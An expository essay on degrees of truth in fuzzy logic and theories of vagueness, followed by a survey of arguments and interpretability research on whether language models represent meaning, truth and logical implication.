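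In fuzzy logic, each conditional can be almost true. Suppose someone starts with one grain of sand and adds a teaspoonful 100 times, until there is clearly a heap. Let "one grain is not a heap" be completely true, and give each of the 100 conditionals a degree of truth of 0.99. Combining the premises with "and" gives a minimum degree of truth for the conclusion that the sand is still not a heap.

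| Conditionals used | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0 |

Only Łukasiewicz logic gives the result we want, with every step almost true and the conclusion completely false. The degree of "this is not a heap" can fall by 0.01 with each teaspoonful, which gives each conditional a degree of 0.99. In Gödel logic, conditionals of 0.99 would give "this is not a heap" a degree of at least 0.99 even for 100 teaspoonfuls of sand. To avoid that, a Gödel logician has to deny that every step is almost true. If the degree of "not a heap" falls from 0.50 to 0.49 at some step, for example, Gödel logic gives the conditional a degree of only 0.49.

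The feature of Łukasiewicz logic that solves the paradox is a nuisance in a long deduction that we want to trust. After 100 premises of degree 0.99, the conclusion's guaranteed degree of truth has fallen to 0. The conclusion might still be completely true, but the derivation no longer gives any reason to think so. A system can avoid this loss by starting from completely true premises, since combining them by "and" gives a completely true result, but then it makes no use of degrees.

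Noisy data with crisp meanings can give the same three numbers. Suppose a derivation needs 100 records, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The probability that they are all right is 0.99 if the errors always occur together, about 0.37 if they are independent, and 0 if exactly one record is always wrong. Fuzzy semantics is no better at preserving the guarantee, and it can be worse. If a derivation uses one doubtful record 100 times, the chance that the record is wrong is still only 1 per cent. But if it uses a rule of degree 0.99 a hundred times in product or Łukasiewicz logic, each use lowers the guarantee.

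### "Tall and not tall"

The main objection to degrees of truth is that they can make a contradiction half true, when it ought to be false. Many people who use fuzzy logic give "A and B" the smaller of the two degrees, as in Gödel logic, but give "not A" 1 minus the degree of A, as in Łukasiewicz logic. If Jim is tall to degree 0.5, then "Jim is not tall" also has degree 0.5, and so does "Jim is tall and not tall".

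Other choices avoid this result but create new problems. Gödel logic's own "not" makes the contradiction completely false, but it also makes "Jim is not tall" completely false if Jim is tall to any degree above 0, even 0.01. Łukasiewicz logic gives the contradiction the desired degree, 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, but it also gives "Jim is tall and Jim is tall" a degree of 0.

An example in *An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences* (Cremers and Kalvelyte, 2024) shows that no formula for "and" can solve this problem if it uses only the degrees of the parts. Jim is exactly as tall as he is not tall, and Tim is slightly shorter than Jim. "Tim is tall and Jim is tall" could be acceptable, but "Tim is tall and Jim is not tall" must be false, because Tim is the shorter of the two. Yet "Jim is tall" and "Jim is not tall" both have degree 0.5, so any such formula must give the two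 combined sentences the same value. The degrees leave out the fact that the parts of each sentence are about the same scale of height.

Two older theories avoid the problem by keeping classical logic. Kit Fine's supervaluation theory, from 1975, evaluates a sentence under every reasonable way of making its vague words precise. Suppose the reasonable cutoffs for "tall" run from 175 to 185 centimetres, Jim is 180 and Tim is 179. "Jim is tall" is true under some cutoffs and false under others, so it is neither true nor false overall. "Jim is tall and not tall" is false under every cutoff, so it is false overall. So is "Tim is tall and Jim is not", because Jim reaches every cutoff that Tim reaches.

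Timothy Williamson argued in 1994 that "tall" has one exact cutoff and nobody knows where it is. On his theory, vagueness is a kind of uncertainty, because someone who measured a flat perfectly would still not know where "small" ends.

On either theory, a classical derivation is reliable no matter how many steps it has. If the premises are true under every reasonable cutoff, so is the conclusion. A program could let the cutoff vary from one possible world to another, much as a probabilistic database does with Fred's employer.

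Both theories have counterintuitive consequences in the heap paradox. Under every way of making "heap" precise, some teaspoonful turns the sand into a heap. Supervaluation therefore counts "some teaspoonful makes the difference" as true, even though no particular teaspoonful can be said to make it. On Williamson's theory, one particular teaspoonful really does make the difference. Chapman describes a version of this view in which a man with 438 hairs is not bald and a man with 437 is, and calls it silly. Chapman also remarks that nobody seems really happy with any version of supervaluation.

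The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith goes further and argues that no theory of vagueness without degrees of truth can be correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith's central principle is that if we can't tell two things apart, statements of the same form about them should be close in truth. A sharp boundary breaks this principle, because one extra hair can take a sentence from true to false. Smith's own theory allows a language to have many acceptable fuzzy interpretations at once, which helps answer the complaint that a degree of truth like 0.7384261 is absurdly exact. Cremers and Kalvelyte think the objection about Tim and Jim still applies to his theory. Defenders of degrees reply that the sentences in that objection sound false because they can never reach a high degree of truth, so nobody would have a reason to assert them.

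### How people judge vague sentences

Cremers and Kalvelyte, at Vilnius University, tested which of the three fuzzy logics best matches how people judge sentences such as "all of the students are tall". They recruited 295 people online and excluded 13 who answered carelessly. Each participant saw one of 12 adjectives, such as "tall", "expensive" or "spicy", along with eight items and their measurements, for instance eight students and their heights. The participant first used sliders to rate how well the adjective applied to each item.

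The participant then judged four sentences about some of the same items, such as "all of the students who drink coffee are tall". The screen showed which students drank coffee, so only the adjective was vague. Each sentence used a different one of seven constructions: "all", "some", "none", "two", "three", a list of two named items, and a list of three.

This design lets researchers predict each person's later answers from their earlier ratings. If someone rates student A as tall to degree 0.8 and student B to degree 0.6, Gödel logic predicts 0.6 for "students A and B are tall", product logic predicts 0.48 and Łukasiewicz logic predicts 0.4. Cremers and Kalvelyte compared these predictions, and a baseline that always guessed 0.5, with the actual answers in borderline cases.

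Gödel logic predicted the answers best overall. All three logics did about equally well on lists of two items, but product and Łukasiewicz logic did worse than the baseline on several other constructions, including lists of three. The reason is that both lower the degree as items are added, evidently by more than people do. If three students are each tall to degree 0.7, Gödel logic gives "all three are tall" a degree of 0.7, product logic gives 0.34 and Łukasiewicz logic gives 0.1.

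The logic that best fits these judgements therefore handles the heap worst. A theorem from 1951 implies that formulas of Łukasiewicz logic can represent a certain class of neural networks exactly, which in principle offers a way to read explicit rules off a trained network. But Cremers and Kalvelyte point out that the "and" in such a formula would not mean what people mean by "and", and they found no sign that anyone had built such a system.

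Williamson's theory can make the same predictions, so the experiment does not show that people think in degrees of truth. Suppose "tall" has a single unknown cutoff. Two students are both tall if the shorter one is above the cutoff, so the probability that both are tall is the probability that the shorter one is. That is the smaller of the two probabilities, as in Gödel logic. The match requires everyone to be on one scale with one cutoff, as they were in nearly all the sentences in the experiment.

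A sentence like "Ann is tall and rich" could distinguish the two theories. The cutoffs for "tall" and "rich" are presumably unrelated, so someone reasoning about unknown cutoffs should multiply the probabilities, while someone using Gödel logic should still take the smaller degree. Cremers and Kalvelyte left this test for later work.

The older evidence reviewed in the paper points both ways. Experiments published in 2011 found that people partly accept "Mary is tall and not tall" when Mary is a borderline case, which fits fuzzy logic better than the idea that "tall" has a hidden boundary. But a 1999 study found that people treat vagueness much as they treat ordinary ignorance, although a later team using a slightly different design failed to replicate this. In a 2017 experiment, most participants gave "x is big" and "x is not big" probabilities that added up to 1, as classical logic requires,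 but about a quarter gave totals below 1. In 2021, Igor Douven tested how people judge whether something is a "blue vase", given how blue it is and how much of a vase it is, and found that no fuzzy version of "and" fitted their answers well.

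## The argument that language models lack explicit implication

The complaint that language models have no explicit system of implication applies whether meanings are crisp or fuzzy, since a logic of degrees needs rules of inference too. Its defenders rarely set it out step by step, but a fair version has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reliable reasoning requires a system that fixes what follows from what.
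2. Developers train a language model to predict text, and they do not give it such a system.
3. The model does not acquire such a system in training, or at least not one that governs its output.
4. So the model's deductions are not reliable.

The argument looks valid, but "system" can mean two things. If it means stated rules, premise 2 is true of any bare language model and premise 3 is probably true, but premise 1 is doubtful. If it means any process that regularly draws the right conclusions, premise 1 is almost trivially true, but premise 3 depends on what particular networks do, which is hard to determine. The argument fails if "system" has the strict meaning in one premise and the loose meaning in another.

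### Predictable inference

In *Combining learning and reasoning*, a 2019 talk on knowledge graphs, Frank van Harmelen equates semantics with "predictable inference". He describes four steps for building a knowledge graph. The first three are to name everything, draw relations between the named things, and make each name a web address so that anyone can refer to it. The fourth adds the semantics, which consists of types for the things and relations, a hierarchy of types, and constraints on how anyone may interpret the names.

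Suppose a drug company publishes the statement that ibuprofen is an analgesic, and a medical society publishes the statement that every analgesic is a drug. Any program that fully implements the standard can derive that ibuprofen is a drug. The company can predict this without knowing who wrote the program. This is useful on the web, where the publishers of the two statements may never have heard of each other.

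A language model is good at predicting which words occur together. In later slides, *Symbolic & Sub-Symbolic AI*, van Harmelen insists that reasoning about the world differs from reproducing linguistic patterns. "Ibuprofen" and "headache" often appear in the same text, so a good model will assign one a higher probability after the other. But "Ann took ibuprofen" does not entail "Ann had a headache", because she may have had a sore knee. It does entail "Ann or Bob took ibuprofen", even though people would rarely write that next.

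However, the definition alone does not rule out language models. After long experience with a system, we can sometimes predict what it will conclude without any published standard. If a model drew the right conclusions every time, its inferences would be predictable too. The advantage of a standard is that it also covers cases nobody has tried.

Other researchers defend premise 1 on practical grounds. *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues' report of a 2025 seminar, includes a talk abstract by the computer scientist Artur d'Avila Garcez. He wants AI systems to reason logically from what they have learned and to have verifiable properties, such as correctness. One bad hallucination, he writes, is enough to destroy trust for a long time. He thinks having a model write out its steps is the wrong remedy, partly because errors accumulate. Belle and Marcus argue in *The Future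 Is Neuro-Symbolic* that making models bigger is not enough, and point to persistent trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning.

D'Avila Garcez also cites an early proof that a certain kind of neural network can compute the semantics of various logics. So a model can be a neural network and still contain a system of implication. The dispute is about whether training on text produces one.

### The Tortoise and the notebook

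Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue from 1895, makes trouble for anyone who thinks that stated rules are enough. Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a small argument from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) So the two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

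The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then needs it to accept D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise accepts that too. They are still adding steps months later, when the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one and there are several million more to come.

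*Logic, Language, and Calculus* (2020) argues that Achilles confuses a rule of inference with a premise. C is one more sentence inside the argument, whereas modus ponens is a rule about arguments that permits a reasoner to detach the conclusion and assert it alone. Achilles does not apply that rule by adding sentences to the notebook.

Someone who types the rules of logic into a chatbot's prompt is in the same position as Achilles, because the rules become more input that the model still has to apply. A solver avoids the regress because it has an operation that adds Q whenever its memory contains "if P then Q" and P. A programmer wrote that operation, and the processor runs it without needing a further rule about how to run it. Every reasoner, whether a person, a solver or a network, must at some point take a step without looking up a rule for taking it.

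Premise 1 therefore can't require every rule to rest on another stated rule. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) goes further and treats rules as models of regularities in behaviour rather than its source. Inferentialists, who explain meaning through the inferences people accept, hold a similar view of logic. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) describes formal inference as derived from language use.

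A defender of premise 1 can reply that we know much more about the solver than about the network. The solver's rules are short enough for a logician to prove them sound, and nobody has a comparable proof for the billions of parameters in a language model. This is a good reply, but it changes the premise. Stated rules now matter because they let other people establish that the reasoning is reliable, and rules outside the network can serve that purpose.

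*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaProof, a mathematical system from Google DeepMind. Its neural network proposes intermediate results, called lemmas, and the system cannot explain why. But it writes its proofs in the formal language Lean, which checks every step, so the proofs are trustworthy even though the process that found them is opaque.

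### Valid code without a grammar

Premise 2 needs only a small correction, because developers now train models by reward as well as by prediction. But rewarding a network for following modus ponens does not give it a statement of the rule, and nothing forces the network to follow the rule next time. Most of the disagreement is about premise 3.

In *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, Veres (2022) used computer code to make the argument and adopted an older distinction between two kinds of neural network. In an "implementational" network, the computation matches the operations of a symbolic system, so the network is a rule system built from unusual parts. An "eliminative" network has no such match.

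A symbolic system infers P from "P and Q" by operating on the structure of the sentence, so it doesn't matter how long or strange P and Q are. An eliminative network produces P because P was associated with "P and Q" in its training data. Veres thought that language models were eliminative networks, and that such networks would fail when P and Q were complex formulas absent from their training data.

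Programming languages seemed a good test because their designers write down an exact grammar. By 2021, language models produced code that nearly always obeyed it. GPT-Neo, for example, made syntax errors in only about 3 per cent of its solutions to introductory problems. Veres saw a dilemma for anyone who took the success of neural networks as evidence against grammars. If the network implements the grammar, its success supports the symbolic theory. If it doesn't, then it can imitate a system that certainly has a grammar, and we learn nothing about that grammar from its success. Veres preferred the second option and suggested calling language models "corpus models".

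The models of the time seemed to handle the form of code much better than its meaning. The best of them passed every test on only 3.9 per cent of the introductory problems in the same set. In another experiment, a model predicted a program's output slightly more accurately from examples of its inputs and outputs (10.2 per cent) than from the code itself (8.6 per cent). Language models now routinely write working programs, so these figures are only of historical interest.

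The dilemma was about whether neural networks can refute a theory of grammar, not whether they are reliable. It also leaves out the possibility that a network implements only some of the rules, or follows a different procedure that gives the same answers. Two programs can accept the same Python files without sharing any steps, and both can be reliable. Similarly, a network could draw conclusions reliably by a method that looks nothing like modus ponens.

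### Propositions and facts

Mácha's *Language Without Propositions* (2026) defends premise 3 with a different argument. Language models represent meaning at the level of tokens, but only whole propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France, are true or false. If a model has no internal representation of propositions, truth can't constrain what it writes, and it can't reason reliably, because deduction works on propositions.

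Mácha separates this from the more familiar problem that training text contains falsehoods. Even a model trained only on truths might recombine them into something false. According to Mácha, this is why models produce confident claims that appear nowhere in their training data.

Mácha sets three conditions for a machine to represent a proposition. The machine must have a distinct unit with a truth value or a probability. Someone must be able to find and change that unit independently of the others. And the unit must be linked to a verifiable fact, or to a good substitute such as a curated database.

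Language models do badly on the second condition. Mácha cites an experiment in which a model gave the capital of Namibia as "Namibia", and researchers corrected the model to answer "Windhoek". The correction also made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. Changing one record in a database has no such effect on another. Chiatti and colleagues cite recent results that they take to show that such interference is inevitable, because it comes from the same geometry that lets a network generalise.

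The experiment shows that the network's facts are entangled, but the network still contains them. Mácha grants that researchers have found directions in networks' internal activity that correlate with truth, and even that models represent simple propositions, each distributed over a vast number of vectors. This leaves the claim that no single part of the model corresponds to a proposition, which is weaker than the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2025 claim that nothing in the model does. It isn't obvious why deduction would need a single part for each proposition. Mácha also says that the middle layers, where researchers have located some of these facts, take shape in post-training. That is a mistake, because pretraining sets the parameters of every layer.

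The step from propositions to deduction is weaker still. Mácha discusses the inference "If it rains, the path will be wet. It is raining. Therefore ..." and argues that the model must be able to ascertain whether it is raining. But the conclusion follows from the premises whether or not it is raining, so a solver can derive it without that information. A reasoner needs contact with the facts to know that a conclusion is true, but not to know that it follows from the premises. Mácha's third condition may therefore help to explain false statements, but it has no bearing on implication.

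As a remedy, Mácha proposes giving each simple proposition its own independent direction in the network's vector space, so that people could change one without disturbing the rest. But entailment is a kind of dependence, so a store of completely independent propositions would contain no entailments between them, and the system would still need rules for combining them. Mácha leaves those logical relations to a higher level of the system and presents the proposal as a research programme.

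The philosopher David Chalmers is more optimistic about current models. He points out that developers reward true answers, though imperfectly, and that predicting text very well may require mostly true beliefs about the world. He answers the objection that models make many mistakes by noting that people also make many.

Mácha answers with Donald Davidson's principle of charity, under which we can treat speakers as having beliefs only if most of what they hold true is true by our standards. Mácha thinks language models hallucinate too much to qualify. But the principle allows for many mistakes as long as most of what a speaker holds true is true, and a chatbot that invents one reference in an otherwise accurate answer seems to fit that description.

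### Learning "every" from examples

*Limits for learning with Language Models* (Asher, Bhar and colleagues, 2023) offers a stronger argument, a mathematical proof that language models cannot learn the meaning of "every". If this is right, the models cannot learn entailment either, because its definition relies on "every".

In their set-up, a string of statements such as "object 1 is blue, object 2 is blue, object 3 is not blue" describes a small world. The learner has to judge which strings are consistent with "every object is blue". "Every" applies to collections of any size, including infinite ones, so judging correctly for up to 20 objects, say, is not enough. The learner sees only finite strings and must work out the rule for infinite ones from them.

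Asher and colleagues count a rule as learned if, after a finite amount of training, the probability that the learner gives to a string under the rule is above a single threshold when the string fits the rule and below it otherwise. They prove that a learner cannot do this if it meets either of two conditions.

One condition is that probabilities shrink as strings get longer. A language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive pieces. If each new statement that an object is blue had a probability of 0.99, a string of 1,000 such statements would have a probability of about 0.00004. Wherever the threshold is, the probability of a long enough string falls below it, even if every object is blue.

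The other condition is that the learner starts with no preference among the possible rules and treats different lengths as unrelated. Suppose it has mastered strings of 20 objects and is now given strings of 30. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to continue with ten more objects, and only one is all blue. Nothing the learner has seen favours a rule that selects the all-blue continuation.

Asher and colleagues extend the result with the Borel hierarchy, a classification of sets of infinite strings. A finite beginning of a string settles whether "the first object is blue" is true, and a model can learn some concepts of this kind. It cannot learn "every object is blue", because no finite beginning can establish it, or "some object is blue", because no finite beginning can rule it out. Asher and colleagues list many other words that depend on "every", including "always", "never" and "if". They also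 conclude that each model has a maximum string length beyond which it cannot learn even the finite version of "every".

Today's models do meet the first condition, but it concerns the wrong probability. A model can judge a list even if it assigns that list a low probability. If a user gives it a list and asks whether everything on it is blue, the relevant probability is that of the answer "yes", which need not fall as the list grows. Any particular sequence of 1,000 coin tosses is extremely improbable, but anyone can check whether it is all heads.

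The second condition probably doesn't hold for real networks. A network uses the same parameters for object 5 as for object 500, so what it learns from short lists affects how it treats long ones, for better or worse. The condition would also stop people from learning "every", since they too have seen only finitely many examples. Asher and colleagues reply that their result goes beyond the ordinary problem of induction because it sets a finite limit for each model. But their remedy is to restrict the rules a learner considers by building in knowledge of language, and a network's design and training already restrict those rules to some degree. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their claims hold under other assumptions about learning.

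The theorem also describes a model that learns only from strings of text and answers by predicting them. It does not cover training with rewards for correct answers, or models that write out intermediate steps. A reasoning model can go down a list one object at a time, noting each colour and stopping at the first exception. It then needs a rule for one object and a rule for moving on, rather than a separate rule for every list length. It can handle only a limited amount of text, just as a person working on paper has only a limited amount of paper.

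For infinite lists, *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) discusses a more lenient standard called learning in the limit. The learner may revise its answer as evidence arrives, as long as it eventually settles on the right one. For "every object is blue", it can answer "true" until it encounters an object that isn't blue, and "false" from then on. It changes its answer at most once, but if every object is blue, it can never confirm that its answer is final.

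This works only if "blue" keeps the same meaning as the list grows. The philosopher Saul Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, asked how anyone could be sure of that. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit both ordinary addition and an operation that gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. This is a serious puzzle about rules, but it applies to people as much as to language models.

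To reason correctly with "every", a model has to apply universal elimination and a few other rules to finite strings. It doesn't have to inspect an infinite list, because the usual rules of first-order logic are complete. Asher and colleagues are right that a model which treats "every" as a long series of "ands" will contradict itself in a large enough domain, but they have not shown that language models must treat "every" this way.

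Their experiments were small. They gave BERT-large, a model from 2018, ten lists of two coloured objects and asked whether everything was the same colour. It was right about all five lists where the colours matched and wrong about the other five, as if it always answered "yes". RoBERTa-large, from 2019, was right about all nine lists that had no exception but only four of the 53 that had one, and it missed every exception in lists of five or more. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT did better, though their answers changed from one day to the next. None of these results test the theorem, because it gives no way to calculate a model's limit and is consistent with a limit of any size.

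Another theorem supports the opposite conclusion. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved that the probabilities of a perfect language model could be used to work out which sentences entail which. The idea is that people try not to waste words. Someone who has just written "Ann bought a red car" has little reason to add "Ann bought a car", so entailment affects which sentences follow which. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) describes the resulting test, which calculates a score from the probabilities of sentences occurring together. A score of about 0 indicates entailment.

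This theorem also has demanding assumptions. The model must have learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, and the writers must follow principles of efficient communication, though real writers often repeat themselves. The two theorems don't contradict each other, because Merrill and colleagues ask what information ideal text contains, while Asher and colleagues ask what a certain kind of learner could learn from text. Merrill and colleagues do show that we can't conclude a model has learned nothing about implication just because it was trained only on text. We would need to study the model's internal states to find out whether it uses what it has learned.

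### Three meanings of "not reliable"

The conclusion that a language model's deductions are unreliable could mean that they are not guaranteed to be correct, that they are often wrong, or that they are not deductions at all.

Nobody has proved that a general-purpose language model draws only valid conclusions, and even a million correct answers would not prove that the next one will be correct. Chiatti and colleagues describe the checks that come with external tools as guarantees that language models currently lack. People offer no such guarantee either, which is why mathematicians check each other's proofs. How much the lack of a guarantee matters depends on the task. Asher and colleagues mention a robot told to tighten every screw of a door, or never to walk on an airplane wing, and for such instructions being mostly right is not enough.

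None of the premises implies how often models are wrong. A model without explicit rules could make a mistake in every second deduction or in one out of a million. We can only find the error rate by testing a particular model on a particular kind of problem, and the rate may change with the next model.

The claim that models do not reason at all is about how they reach their answers, so error rates alone can't settle it. A student can make mistakes while doing algebra, and a table of stored answers could get full marks without any reasoning. Better evidence would come from testing models on problems that keep the same logical form but use unfamiliar words, and from examining what happens inside the network. Veres's description of a network that merely associates "P and Q" with P is a claim about how models reach their answers. Van Harmelen's contrast between reasoning and reproducing patterns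 sounds like one too, but he also co-wrote the paper by Chiatti and colleagues, which credits language models with an informal, "latent" form of reasoning and places it at the opposite end of a scale from formal reasoning.

Asher and colleagues say in their abstract that they prove language models cannot learn entailment, and infer that the models will go on working "without formal guarantees". Models do lack such guarantees, whether or not the theorem holds, but this doesn't show that they cannot learn entailment. That stronger claim depends on the theorem and on assumptions about learning that current models probably don't meet.

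## What language models represent of meaning and implication

A system of implication can exist without being written down. People drew valid conclusions long before anyone stated a rule of inference. The four-premise argument against language models therefore needs the stronger claim that training leaves no such system in the network. Whether that claim is true depends partly on what meaning is and partly on what researchers find when they examine the network's internals.

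### Meaning as a role in inference

Standard semantics starts with truth conditions and uses them to define entailment. The philosopher Robert Brandom starts with inference instead in his 1994 book *Making It Explicit*. His theory, inferentialism, holds that a sentence's meaning is its role in inference, which includes what supports it, what follows from it and what it rules out. Saying that an apple is green, for example, rules out saying that it is red.

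Brandom builds on Wilfrid Sellars, who discussed inferences like "this is an apple, so it is a fruit". A logician would say that this leaves out a premise, "all apples are fruit". Sellars and Brandom call it a material inference and consider it good without that premise, because accepting it is part of using "apple" and "fruit" properly. Logical words come later and let speakers state rules they already follow, such as "all apples are fruit".

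Yuzuki Arai and Sho Tsugawa argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that inferentialism, which explains meaning by relations between sentences, suits language models well. Older symbolic programs started with logical rules and struggled with everyday inferences, which a language model learns from text without starting from such rules. A text-only model also has no contact with apples, so if someone replaced every "apples are red" in its training text with "apples are rainbow-coloured", its output would presumably reflect the change. Inferentialism can still account for meaning in such a model, while a theory based on truth about the outside world has trouble doing so.

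The main difficulty is that Brandom's theory is about correct inferences, while a network trained to predict text learns the inferences people write down, which are often incorrect. Arai and Tsugawa reply that developers also train chatbots on human ratings, and that a bad rating works like the disapproval by which a community enforces its norms. This is only partly convincing, because raters may prefer a fallacy to a proof if the fallacy is better written. Rewarding correct answers to problems that can be checked comes closer to a norm of correctness, at least in mathematics and programming.

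Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised another objection to such theories in 1991. If people infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", inferentialism seems to make danger part of the meaning of "brown cow", although the inference depends on facts about cows. Arai and Tsugawa answer that language models learn "all bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, and that Quine had already questioned any sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact. This may describe language models accurately, but it will not reassure anyone who wants reliable deductions. A good reasoner has to distinguish inferences that are logically guaranteed, such as "Ann took ibuprofen, so Ann or Bob did", from those that are only plausible, such as "Ann took ibuprofen, so she had a headache".

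Arai and Tsugawa also admit that Brandom's theory works with whole propositions, while a network calculates with continuous vectors. Inferentialism therefore shows how a language model could have meanings that nobody supplied, but it does not show that the model's inferences are good.

### Søgaard's six positions

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential meaning, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential meaning, which connects words to things in the world. He finds five positions in the literature and adds his own.

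| Position | Inferential meaning | Referential meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | No | No |
| **2** | Yes | No |
| **3** | Yes | Yes, because the network's internal structure resembles that of the world |
| **4** | Yes | Yes, because its words come from people who use them to refer |
| **5** | Yes | Only in chatbots, because people gave them feedback |
| **6 (Søgaard)** | Yes | Yes, for both of the reasons in positions 3 and 4 |

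Against the first position, Søgaard argues that language models are too small to memorise their training text, so they have to guess, and guessing well requires knowledge. Inferring that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle, for example, requires knowing that cars are vehicles. Against the second, he points out that researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by matching the word vectors of two languages, without any translated examples. This would be hard to explain if the vectors reflected only relations within each language.

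Søgaard argues against the fifth position with a thought experiment. Suppose a developer puts a model through the feedback stage, but the model already converses so well that none of its parameters change. The networks before and after this stage are identical, but the fifth position implies that only one of them understands language, which Søgaard finds absurd.

The fourth position has difficulty explaining a case in which two models learn from the same text and both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One does so because it associates slamming with doors, the other because it associates Benny with doors. The first seems to understand more, even though both have the same connections to human speakers. Søgaard ends up allowing reference to come from both internal structure and connections to speakers. Internal structure may fix the meaning of colour words, for example, while a name like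 "James" refers to someone because people once gave him that name and others picked it up.

Most of this dispute concerns reference, but implication needs only inferential meaning. Supporters of five of the six positions accept that language models have inferential meaning, and Søgaard suspects that supporters of the first would too if pressed. But his test for it is easy to pass. A system has inferential meaning if it contains a "world model", which he defines as a broad network of concepts with relations that people can partly interpret. WordNet, a database of English words, would pass, although it needs a separate program to draw any conclusion from its record that a car is a vehicle.

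### Discrete parts in a continuous system

Boleda (2025) argues in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* that trained networks develop nearly discrete representations alongside continuous ones because language has both discrete and continuous aspects. "A student is crossing the street" is right and "a student are crossing the street" is wrong, with nothing in between, but there is no exact rule for when to use "swift" instead of "fast".

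A network can produce both graded and switch-like responses because many of its functions are curved. One example is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). When its input rises from 0 to 1, its output rises from 0.5 to about 0.73, which is a graded response. When the input rises from 6 to 7, the output rises only from about 0.998 to 0.999, so the function behaves like a switch that is already on.

Boleda counts a part of a network as near-symbolic if it is small and helps determine how the network handles one linguistic construction. In a 2019 experiment, researchers changed the activity of a single neuron in a translation network, and the network's Spanish translation of "the interested parties" changed from the feminine "las partes interesadas" to the masculine "los partidos interesados". Both are correct, but the second refers to political parties.

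A 2023 study traced a longer process in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the network finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. Separate components perform these steps, and a later study found the same mechanism in a larger GPT-2 model. Disabling some of the components caused others to partly take over their function, which would not happen if the process were a simple list of rules. Another analysis of GPT-2 small found that about 90 per cent of its attention heads, the components that move information between words, performed several unrelated functions.

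These examples mostly concern grammar. A reviewer objected that nobody had shown that such mechanisms scale up to the logical inferences that symbolic systems handle, and Boleda accepts that there is much less research on this. But Boleda cites a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model used the same circuitry for addition in very different contexts and stored intermediate results for later use.

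### Representations of truth and validity

If a network tracks implication, it might also represent which statements are true. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested this in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to find a single direction in a network's activity that separates true statements from false ones. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means that it ranks every false statement above every true one.

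In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4. But from layer 4 to layer 10, the same probes scored about 0 on negated sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". We would expect this if the probes detected whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". The problem disappeared in the middle layers, so the network seems to process negation several layers after it matches the city to the country.

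The probes did worse on statements that required intermediate results, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. These results count against a single, general marker of truth. They do not show that the information is missing, because Poulis and colleagues looked only for linear patterns at the last token of each statement. Longer problems also had longer sentences, which may have affected the probes.

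A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested this in the language model Minerva-7B with a probe that distinguished true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77. Removing the direction the probe used from the model's activity didn't restore the true answer on any of 25 prompts where the model had suppressed it. Removing a different direction, associated with the false answer, restored it on 11 of them.

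Other truth directions do affect behaviour, but only slightly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) shifted a model's activity along several of them. Most of the directions specific to one kind of statement made the model more truthful, by an average of 0.05 on the study's measure, but the general direction made it less truthful.

Validity is closer to implication than truth is. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) gave ten models syllogisms such as "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats." This syllogism is valid as long as canines exist, but its conclusion is false. For each layer, they averaged the network's activity separately for when it was about to answer "valid" and "invalid", and called the difference between the two averages a "validity direction". They found a "plausibility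 direction" in the same way by asking whether the conclusions were true.

Adding or subtracting the validity direction in late layers reversed nearly all of the models' verdicts. The plausibility direction could also reverse them in some late layers. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models the researchers examined most closely (1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated). Directions for two unrelated judgements, such as whether a request was harmful, had cosine similarities with the validity direction between −0.17 and 0.13.

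This overlap is consistent with the models' mistakes. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out any steps, it was right about every valid syllogism with a true conclusion but only 61 per cent of valid ones with a false conclusion. Across models and prompts, this bias was larger when the directions were more similar. The researchers also added the difference between the network's average activity on the two tasks, which reduced the bias from 0.35 to 0.07 on a scale where 0 means that plausibility makes no difference to accuracy. Overall accuracy barely changed.

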